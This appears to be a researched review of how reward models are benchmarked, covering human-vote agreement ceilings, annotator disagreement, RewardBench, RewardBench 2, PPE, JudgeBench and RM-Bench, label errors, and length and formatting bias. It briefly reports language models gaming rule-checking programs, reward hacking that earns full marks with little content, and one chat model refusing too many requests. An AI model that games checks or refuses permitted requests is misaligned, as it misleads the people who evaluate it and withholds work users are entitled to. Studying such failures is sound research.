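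With several votes on each pair, one can also estimate the ceiling directly by counting how often individual votes match the majority. On MT-Bench, this gave 90% for untied votes on the first question, slightly above the formula's 89.4%. Rounding could explain the difference, but the method also overstates the ceiling if the majority includes the vote being checked. For example, when people are evenly divided on a pair, the majority of three votes matches 75% of those three votes on average, but nobody could predict a fourth vote more than half the time.

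Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows that estimates of the ceiling can vary widely with the statistical method. An average of 3.41 annotators labelled each text for emotion. With seven emotions to choose from, different methods put the unavoidable error anywhere from 25.8% to 39.1% on the same labels. Inoshita therefore estimates the ceiling from half of the annotators and tests it on the other half. A choice between two answers should be easier to handle than seven emotions, but preference datasets rarely have many more annotators per item.

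### What an accuracy of 79.8% requires

The formula also works in reverse. A model that scores $s$ on single votes shows that the ceiling is at least $s$, and therefore that

$$a \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

For a model to score 79.8% on PPE, as the experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model did, two random voters must agree on at least about 68% of pairs. The minimum is 65% for the released version's score of 77.3%, and 63% for the 75.3% that Arena's own model scored on more recent votes. These minimums assume that the model always sides with the majority and that voters split in the same proportion on every pair. If the split instead varies from pair to pair, following a symmetric beta distribution, a model that always sides with the majority can reach 79.8% only if two random voters agree on about 72% of pairs.

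PPE can't be used to measure the agreement rate, because each of its pairs has a single vote. The closest evidence comes from the relabelling experiment, in which voters and experts agreed on 73% to 83% of comparisons. Those rates are above the 68% needed for a ceiling of 79.8%, so a score that high is not implausible. But choosing between responses from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B is easier than choosing between those in most PPE pairs. If PPE's voters would agree on only 63% of its pairs, the ceiling would be at most 75.5%. Both Skywork scores would exceed it, which would suggest that labels had leaked or that an assumption in the derivation is false. Collecting several new votes on each of a few hundred PPE pairs would help to establish the agreement rate.

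The derivation assumes that all votes come independently from one population. On Arena, the voter wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted, whereas someone who relabels the pair later has to guess. The two may therefore agree less often than two people who would both have typed that prompt. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voters as a large and changing public with rising standards, so votes cast a year apart may not come from the same population. Votes may also not be independent, for example when labellers discuss difficult cases in a shared chat room.

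A second assumption is that the model has no information about the voter. A prompt's language, subject and spelling all give clues about the person who typed it, and a model that uses them can do better than the general public's split on the two answers would allow. The last assumption is that the model wasn't trained on the test's labels. A model that was could reproduce them and exceed any ceiling, and the Skywork models may have been trained on PPE's votes.

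Labeling each pair by majority vote raises the ceiling. On a pair that splits 73 to 27, the popular answer matches a single vote 73% of the time, the majority of three votes 82% of the time and the majority of five 87% of the time. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, the ceiling can be as high as 94.2% for three-vote majorities, compared with 85.4% for single votes. The lowest possible ceiling stays at 75%, because extra votes do not make an evenly split pair easier to predict. HelpSteer2-Preference went further by dropping contested pairs. A test built that way can have a ceiling close to 100%, but only for questions on which people agree.

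### Why people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied individual annotators' choices in HelpSteer2, including those its developers had filtered out, and in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

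The 39% figure is not the rate at which any two annotators disagree. On a pair of responses that splits people 80 to 20, two people disagree 32% of the time, but a group of four fails to be unanimous 59% of the time. Disagreement also depends on what people are judging. In their paper on the diffusion reward model, Wang and colleagues found that MultiPref annotators made opposing choices on 46% of pairs when judging overall preference, counting slight preferences. On harmlessness, the annotators agreed completely on 87% of pairs.

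To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause, and these were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
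| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and its two answers are 356 and 53 words long. For the HelpSteer2 prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer describes being a database server and the other starts to act like one. On a MultiPref question about Schrödinger's cat, the annotators disagreed over how technical the explanation should be. Three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was also imperfect, with a kappa just under 0.6.

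A reward model could flag contested pairs by giving the two answers nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a contested pair had a smaller score difference than a pair with high agreement, where guessing would give 50%. On MultiPref, the figure was 49% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and only 40% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Training a model on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's did not help. The researchers' best models that output a distribution of scores reached 58% to 65%, with little or no loss of accuracy. An LLM judge also failed to separate contested pairs from the rest, picking a winner on 76% of MultiPref's most sharply divided pairs and on 73% of those with high agreement.

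This disagreement may be mostly noise. If so, the majority's choice is the best estimate of the right answer, and filtering is sound practice. Several findings support this. Experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 points more often than with Arena voters, and the Arena researchers attribute most of that gap to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. When MT-Bench's developers showed experts a GPT-4 judgement that contradicted their own, the experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their minds in 34%. Some of that may be deference, but it suggests that many of the original choices were not firmly held.

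People may instead disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Even the Arena experts, who had checked the facts, disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons, mostly because the prompt had no single correct answer. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that 24% of answers received both low and high helpfulness ratings. This also fits the explanation that people want different things, since careless rating would more often scatter scores around a middle value.

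Both causes clearly contribute, but their shares are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the pairs themselves, and a hurried choice between a long answer and a short one looks much like a considered preference about length. Showing the same person the same pair twice would help separate the causes, but all the agreement rates above compare different people.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a split of 73 to 27 could mean that 73% of people always prefer the first answer, or that everyone prefers it 73% of the time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from annotators with fixed tastes. Each answer has a true value, each person adds their own bias to it, and the person always chooses the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the differences in bias have a logistic distribution.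 They note that it can also be derived by treating each comparison as random.

For anonymous votes, the ceiling is 73% whether the split reflects taste or noise. A model given each voter's tastes could approach 100% if the split reflects taste, but would remain at 73% if it is noise. This is one reason some newer benchmarks test predictions of individual users' preferences. If the split is noise, training with a reward model that matches the majority steers the policy model towards the answer that suits everyone best. If it reflects taste, the same reward model consistently gives the higher score to an answer that 27% of users like less, even if its accuracy on majority labels is 100%.

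## How often do they pick the answer that is verifiably better?

Open reward models pick the better answer in about 95% of pairs on RewardBench, the oldest of the verified-answer benchmarks. On its successor, RewardBench 2, they have to find one good answer among four. The best did so on about 77% of prompts when the test came out in 2025, and a later model reached 84%. Leading models typically score over 90% on safety and about 70% on maths, but only about 40% on judging whether an answer obeys a precise instruction.

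### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for reward models, which went online in 2024. It has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories. In many pairs, one answer is better for a specific reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

Land and Bikel (2026) trace where the pairs came from in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. In the Chat category, the chosen answer usually comes from a language model that wins most head-to-head comparisons and the rejected one from a model that loses most of them. Many Chat Hard pairs are meant to mislead, with a rejected answer that is fluent but responds to a slightly different request. Safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a helpful answer when it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning pairs consist of working and buggy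 code, or correct and flawed mathematical solutions.

Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement listed Starling-RM-34B first among the top models. Newer models soon came close to the maximum score. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B reached 90.4%, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 reached 94.3% and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B reached 95.1%. GPT-4o as a judge scored 86.7%, although it matched more of PPE's human votes than any of these three.

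High RewardBench scores were a poor sign of general ability. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, compared 31 open reward models and found that raising RewardBench scores from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably raise scores on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their scores near 95% were hardly independent. Starling-RM-34B, the early leader, scores 45.5% on RewardBench 2.

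### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025 and published it at ICLR in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are chatbot users' questions that no earlier test had used. The researchers also checked the prompts against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap.

| Domain | Prompts | What the good answer does | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
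| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two LLM judges that agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint | A checking program |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Declines what it should decline | GPT-4o with a rubric, and a manual check of half the items |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The way the answers were produced |
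| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | Manual check |

For Factuality, the researchers mixed ordinary answers with answers from models they had told to include subtle mistakes. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural mistakes than the deliberate ones.

The test of precise instructions adds a constraint to a user's prompt and pairs it with one answer that meets the constraint and three that don't. All four answers come from the same language model. Otherwise, a good answer that broke the constraint might be compared with a poor one that met it, and it would be unclear which was better. For the same reason, the test excludes constraints that ruined the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. These choices leave little besides the constraint for a reward model to use in telling the answers apart.

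The maths questions range from school geometry to university chemistry and calculus. Several strong language models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the answer key. A small language model then compared each answer with the key. It sometimes made mistakes, so the researchers checked all the items by hand.

Each Safety item has one answer that rightly declines a request, at least in part, and three that comply. Recent language models usually decline correctly, so the researchers had to instruct some of them to comply with such requests to get enough bad answers. A reward model that simply favoured caution would do well here, so a score above 90% is weak evidence that a model can recognise a needless refusal.

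For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and answers to the rewritten prompt serve as the rejected answers. The researchers verified that this method works in general but did not check each item.

Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one should be wider than the gap between the best and worst right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.7, "violet" 4.1 and "brown" 3.9. It meets the first condition because all three right answers beat brown, but it fails the second because violet leads brown by only 0.2 while red leads violet by 0.9. In RLHF, such a model would reward a switch from violet to red far more than a switch from brown to violet.

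### Scores on RewardBench 2

| Scorer | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 37.2% | 69.9% | 78.5% | 83.2% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 41.9% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 90.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 77.2% | 55.3% | 81.1% | 65.7% | 83.4% | 86.7% | 90.9% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 87.2% | 90.1% | 96.8% | 91.3% |
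| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 49.1% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 66.2% | 77.6% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| The same, experimental version | 86.5% | 67.8% | 83.1% | 87.9% | 83.9% | 99.2% | 97.3% |

The first three rows show some of the top scores at release. Guessing gives 25% in every domain except Ties, so QRM-Gemma-2-27B's 37.2% on precise instructions is only modestly better than chance. LMUnit is a generative reward model that grades answers against written criteria.

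Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats QRM-Gemma-2-27B by 7.4 points on average. Most of that lead comes from the precise instructions domain, where it is 29 points ahead. The average weights all six domains equally, so this one contributes 4.8 of the 7.4 points, although it has fewer than a tenth of the prompts. Skywork's score of 66.2% in this domain has a 95% interval of about ±7 points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

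Scores on Ties did not improve. The Skywork model scores 5 points below INF-ORM and 9 below LMUnit, and the smaller models in its family score far lower, down to 34.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Those small models evidently give equally good answers very different scores, or fail to score all the right answers above the wrong ones.

The same Skywork model was still near the top in 2026. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) ranks it second, at 84.1%, in a comparison of published methods. Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B, which also grades against written criteria, scores 82.3%, and several other trained reward models score between 67% and 78%. Wang and colleagues published results for their diffusion reward model and others at the end of September. The highest score there is 78.2%, but they left out the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Their own two models score about 66%.

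Newer papers often score the benchmark in their own way, so it is hard to rank current models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its method. This leaves only 60 precise-instruction prompts for testing, so a score near 50% on them has a margin of error of about ±13 points. *Open Rubric System* has an LLM judge compare the good answer with each bad one in both orders, and allows a tie if the two verdicts conflict. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the maths and safety prompts and turns each into three pairs, which gives higher scores than best-of-4.

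### PPE Correctness

The verified half of PPE is closer to how developers use reward models, because all the candidate answers to a prompt come from the same language model and contain its natural mistakes. It has 2,555 sets of 32 answers, with each set written by one of four language models. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from every set.

| Test | Subject | Athene-RM-70B | Eight other open reward models | Longer answer wins |
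|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 77% | 54% to 70% | 48% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 79% | 63% to 73% | 50% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 59% | 53% to 57% | 48% |
| MBPP-Plus | Coding | 68% | 44% to 74% | 31% |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 62% | 54% to 64% | 52% |

Athene-RM-70B picked the verifiably better answer 69% of the time on average, and the other models averaged between 56% and 64%. On GPQA, the open models were barely better than guessing, and even Claude 3.5 as a judge reached only 63%. In coding, the longer answer was wrong more than two times out of three, so favoring longer answers lowers accuracy there. Two of the eight models scored below 50%.

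Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the average to 75.1% with Qwen3-8B and to 83.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. J1-Llama-70B, a generative reward model almost nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B, reached 72.9%.

Pairwise accuracy understates how often a reward model picks a wrong answer from a long list. Wang and colleagues tested how often the answer that their diffusion reward model scored highest was correct. The figure was 51.2% with two candidates and 57.6% with all 32. A perfect scorer would reach 100% with 32 candidates, because Frick and colleagues had discarded every prompt with no correct answer. The model's pairwise accuracy on the same benchmark is about 63%, but with 32 candidates it picked a wrong answer on 42.4% of prompts.

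### JudgeBench and RMB

JudgeBench also pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. According to Land and Bikel, GPT-4o answered each difficult question several times, and the developers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The two answers in a pair therefore have a similar style. GPT-4o itself picks the correct one only 59.8% of the time.

| Scorer | Average | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
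|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini (low) | 74.8% | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.2% | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| The same, experimental version | 83.4% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% |

OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its "low" and "high" settings indicate how much it writes. On high, it beats the released Skywork model by 6.2 points on an average that gives the four subjects equal weight. Coding, its best subject, has the fewest pairs, and knowledge, its worst, has the most. If every pair counted equally, the lead would be about 3 points, using the proportions of the set that Land and Bikel used. The Skywork model takes far less compute to run because it generates no text. Open models that reason have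 since caught up with o3-mini on this test. In the *Skill-RM* comparison, RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 82.0%.

RMB, a 2024 benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, only loosely belongs with the others because its labels record judgements about which answer is better, not checks against an answer key. In its best-of-N part, a model must rank the preferred answer above every alternative. The best Skywork-Reward model of the previous generation got 61.5% and GPT-4o got 66.1%, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B got 82.5%. The format makes a large difference to scores. The diffusion reward model picks the more helpful answer in 80.8% of pairs, but ranks it above all the alternatives only 65.7% of the time.

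### Why exact checks are hard in a single pass

A classifier reward model reads the prompt and answer once before giving a score. It performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, a chunk of text that is often several letters long, and can't reread the text or write out intermediate steps. To check that an answer avoids the letter "u", it would have to encode the spelling of every token, detect a single violation among hundreds of tokens, and retain that information until the end. The violation would then have to outweigh everything else that affects the score, such as tone and relevance. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because general quality is enough to predict the label of most preference pairs.

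Proofs and long calculations are also hard to judge, because one false step spoils the result even if every other line looks correct. Checking a step often means redoing it, and the next step may depend on the outcome. A reward model that writes out its reasoning can record each intermediate result and use it later, while a classifier has to work through the whole chain in a single forward pass.

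The o3-mini results support this explanation. Moving from low to high effort adds 20 points in reasoning and 17 in coding, where a judge can work through the problem or trace what a program does. It adds less than 5 points in knowledge, where more thinking can't supply a missing fact. Maths also gains only about 4 points, though its score at low effort is already higher.

The evidence from RewardBench 2 is more mixed. At release, the best classifier in the published list of top models scored 45.0% on precise instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 55% as judges. But Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 39.7%, so being able to write before judging does not guarantee a high score. It also seems unnecessary, since Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reaches 66.2% in a single pass, which its developers credit to their training data. The model may have learned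 to check such constraints, or it may have learned what compliant answers tend to look like. Testing it on new kinds of constraint would help distinguish these explanations.

### Errors in the labels

A perfect reward model would still lose points wherever a benchmark marks the wrong answer as correct. A majority vote can settle on a common error, two LLM judges can make the same mistake, and a program checks only whether an answer literally follows a rule. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading language models can get full marks from such programs for answers with little content.

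Land and Bikel searched for wrong labels by running 114 models, including six reward models, on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Stronger models normally match a correct label more often than weaker ones. If the label is wrong, the pattern tends to reverse. For each item, they modelled the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the label as

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

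where $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, $c$ is the rate for very weak models and $d$ is the rate for arbitrarily strong ones. They fitted the formula twice, once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and flagged the item if the second version matched the data better.

GPT-5.4 then reviewed the labels after reading other models' arguments for and against them. It judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. This review is not fully independent, because a strong model is likely to agree with other strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed which items looked suspicious, but all strong models may share some errors. The method also flagged 4% of items in GPQA, whose labels come from experts. Land and Bikel attribute these mostly to questions on which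 strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer.

The flags give a rough idea of the ceiling. If a share $f$ of a domain's items is flagged, the share of unsound labels is about

$$u = 0.81f + 0.03(1-f)$$

A perfect reward model would miss all of these items if the labels are wrong, and about half of them if the two answers are equally good. The accuracy ceiling is therefore between $1-u$ and $1-u/2$.

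| RewardBench 2 domain | Flagged items | Rough ceiling | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 10% | 89% to 95% | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 21% | 81% to 90% | 66.2% |
| Maths | 9% | 90% to 95% | 77.6% |
| Safety | 7% | 91% to 96% | 96.7% |
| Focus | 10% | 89% to 94% | 98.4% |

These ranges apply error rates from all seven benchmarks to each domain, so they could be several points off. For precise instructions, the estimate is based on 23 flagged items out of 112. In many of these, the chosen answer satisfies the constraint mechanically, but another answer follows the user's intention better. Even so, at the middle of each range, label errors account for only about half of the model's gap to 100% in Factuality, and less than half in precise instructions and maths.

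The researchers had manually verified every maths item, yet 9% are flagged as suspicious. Some of these flags are false alarms caused by near-duplicate answers, but others point to real mistakes in the chosen answer. The flags also miss some errors, because Land and Bikel left out items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. One omitted item is a maths question whose chosen solution confuses the constants $c$ and $C$.

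The Skywork model scores above the estimated ceiling on Safety and Focus, possibly because it has learned the benchmark's mistakes. Across the preference benchmarks, it agreed with 78% of the labels that the method flagged, compared with 38% for the other reward models. But URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, an older model, must also agree with at least 30 of the 42 Focus labels that Land and Bikel flagged, because it gets only 12 of the 495 Focus prompts wrong (a score of 97.6%). Either many of those labels are right, or reward models can detect which answers came from an altered prompt, even when those answers are just as good.

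By the same calculation, the ceiling for the original RewardBench is roughly 92% to 96% when its four categories are weighted equally. Scores of 95% are already within that range, and the experimental Skywork model's 97.8% is above it. The worst labels are in Chat and Chat Hard, with 13% and 10% of items flagged, respectively. On one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labeled as better wrongly states that women are expected to lead meetings. It got that label because GPT-4 had scored it higher than a shorter, accurate answer.

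JudgeBench inherits errors from the tests that supply its questions. In one problem, a hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the task is to calculate the length of the prey's path to the ground. The correct length is 209.1 metres, but the answer key has 198.7. JudgeBench therefore marks an answer of 198.7 as correct and one of 202.7 as incorrect. A judge that solves the problem correctly has no sound basis for choosing between them, because both are wrong.

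Such errors are most common in the knowledge questions, where 14% of items are flagged, compared with 3% to 7% in the other subjects. Knowledge is also the only subject in which the Skywork model clearly beats o3-mini at high effort, by 9 points. Some of that lead may come from matching errors in the answer key.

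## What happens when length and formatting are controlled?

On RM-Bench, which presents every answer in three styles, the leading open reward model of 2024 did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was longer or had more formatting, picking the right one only 46.6% of the time. A 2025 model reaches 86.5% on the same comparisons, but a related model trained on the same data reaches only 70.1%. Two published corrections for this style bias add 7 to 14 points, but both lower accuracy on pairs where the right answer has the more elaborate style.

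### Adjusting human votes for style

One way to control for style is to leave the answers alone and correct the statistics. Chatbot Arena has offered this since August 2024. Its leaderboard normally comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, with one strength for each language model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for the visible differences between the two answers:

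$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma^{\top} z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two language models, $z$ lists the style differences between their answers, and $\gamma$ gives the effect of each difference on the vote. The first version used length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The length feature is the difference in length divided by the sum of the two lengths, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. If the coefficient for length were 1, an answer twice as long as the other would win 58% of votes between equally strong models.

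The regression estimates each language model's strength together with the style coefficients, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone. Length mattered far more than any formatting feature. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

This kind of adjustment can remove too much. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute the whole benefit to length. The adjustment can also miss relevant differences between answers. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews GPT-4o-mini's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes GPT-4o-mini's frequent lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests. None of the four features covers refusals. In *Does Sentiment Matter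 Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later added emoji and emotional tone to the method, but they warn that a positive tone may itself go together with a better answer.

Style control adjusts the ranking of language models without changing the votes. To measure a reward model's own style bias, researchers need pairs of answers whose style they have set themselves.

### How RM-Bench works

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench from 1,327 prompts in four domains, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. GPT-4o wrote most answers of both kinds, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. People checked the facts in the chat answers, while maths answers were checked against answer keys and code answers with unit tests.

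| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected answer | Chosen answer: concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | A factual error | 40 tokens | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 441 | Helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one | 25 tokens | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 529 | A wrong result | 319 tokens | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 228 | Fails the tests | 503 tokens | 628 | 664 |

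The original answers are detailed and use Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarised that to make a concise one. The styles differ much more in some domains than in others. The fully formatted version is ten times as long as the concise one for chat answers, but only a third longer for code answers.

A hypothetical reward model adds 1.0 to an answer's score for being right, 0.7 for being detailed, and 1.5 for being detailed with Markdown. The table shows the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's for each of the nine pairings of three versions of the right answer with three versions of the wrong one.

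| Right answer | Against a concise wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +1.0 (Normal) | +0.3 (Hard) | −0.5 (Hard) |
| Detailed | +1.7 (Easy) | +1.0 (Normal) | +0.2 (Hard) |
| Detailed with Markdown | +2.5 (Easy) | +1.8 (Easy) | +1.0 (Normal) |

Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons below the diagonal, where the right answer is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy is the average over the three above it, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The imaginary model scores 100% on Easy and Normal and 67% on Hard. If it added only 0.4 to an answer's score for being right, its Hard accuracy would fall to 0% and the other two would stay at 100%.

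A real model can come close to that. In the chat domain, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scores 93.3% on Easy, 72.1% on Normal and 18.6% on Hard. Liu and colleagues' published chat scores seem to come from the 183 prompts mentioned in the paper's text rather than the 129 in its table, because they are exact fractions of 549 comparisons, three per prompt.

Answers matched for style still differ somewhat in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so a preference for length slightly lowers a reward model's accuracy on Normal as well.

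### Scores in 2024 and 2025

Each overall score is the plain average of the four domain scores. The first three rows below come from the original 2024 results, and the rest come from the comparison Liu and colleagues published with Skywork-Reward-V2 in 2025.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | $m$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
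| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 38.1 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
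| The same, experimental version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 | 1.87 | 0.23 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average in 2024, at 70.1%. Its Hard score of 46.6%, which is close to chance, averages very different results across domains. It scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, which implies about 93% in safety. Outside safety, it scored the more elaborate wrong answer above the right one about two times out of three.

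SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as an implicit reward model, had the opposite bias. It was more accurate when style favoured the wrong answer, scoring 60.0% on Hard and 44.5% on Easy in maths. Its Hard score was the second highest in the 2024 results, yet its Normal score was 7 points below Skywork's. A good Hard score can therefore come from a bias toward plain answers. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three measures.

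The gap between Easy and Hard scores is also an imperfect measure of bias. Version 0.2 of the 2024 Skywork model has a gap of 21.2 points, half the original's, mainly because its Easy score fell to 70.5%. Its Hard score rose only to 49.3%.

A rough calculation separates the ability to recognise a right answer from the effect of style. Suppose that the right answer's lead varies from prompt to prompt along a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is $m$ when the styles match, and a style advantage for either answer shifts it by $s$. Then

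$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(m+s) \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(m) \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(m-s)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The table takes $m$ from the Normal score and $s$ from the other two. For the models discussed below, the resulting formula reproduces the published scores to within about 4 points.

For the 2024 Skywork model, $m$ and $s$ are nearly equal, so a more elaborate style counted for about as much as being right. In Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, $s$ is 40% smaller and $m$ is two and a half times as large. The growth in $m$ accounts for most of the improvement in the Hard score. Changing only $m$ would give a score of about 84%, compared with about 61% from changing only $s$. The newer model still responds to style, but its response to the error is usually strong enough to outweigh it.

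INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as the 2024 Skywork model but the same $s$, which shows that size alone had made little difference. Its Normal and Hard scores differ by 26.0 points, although the text of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper gives the gap as 36.

Within the newer family, size does help on Hard. The Qwen3 versions rise from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion, while their Easy scores stay between 90% and 93%. The Llama versions jump from 67.8% at 3 billion parameters to 86.5% at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model makes a similar jump on PPE's votes, which is one reason to be cautious about its near-perfect scores.

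The only style features RM-Bench tests are length and Markdown. Its developers noticed that one reward model strongly favoured code without explanation, a bias the benchmark does not measure. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a study by Fein and colleagues that found persistent biases in five trained reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The biases concerned length, expressions of uncertainty, flattery and the style of particular language models.

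### Where the bias comes from

The training labels already favor longer answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Similarly, always picking the longer answer matches 59.8% of PPE's votes.

Training turns this modest preference for longer answers into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72 for WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), 0.55 for Stack Exchange (upvotes) and 0.67 for RLCD (automatically generated preferences).

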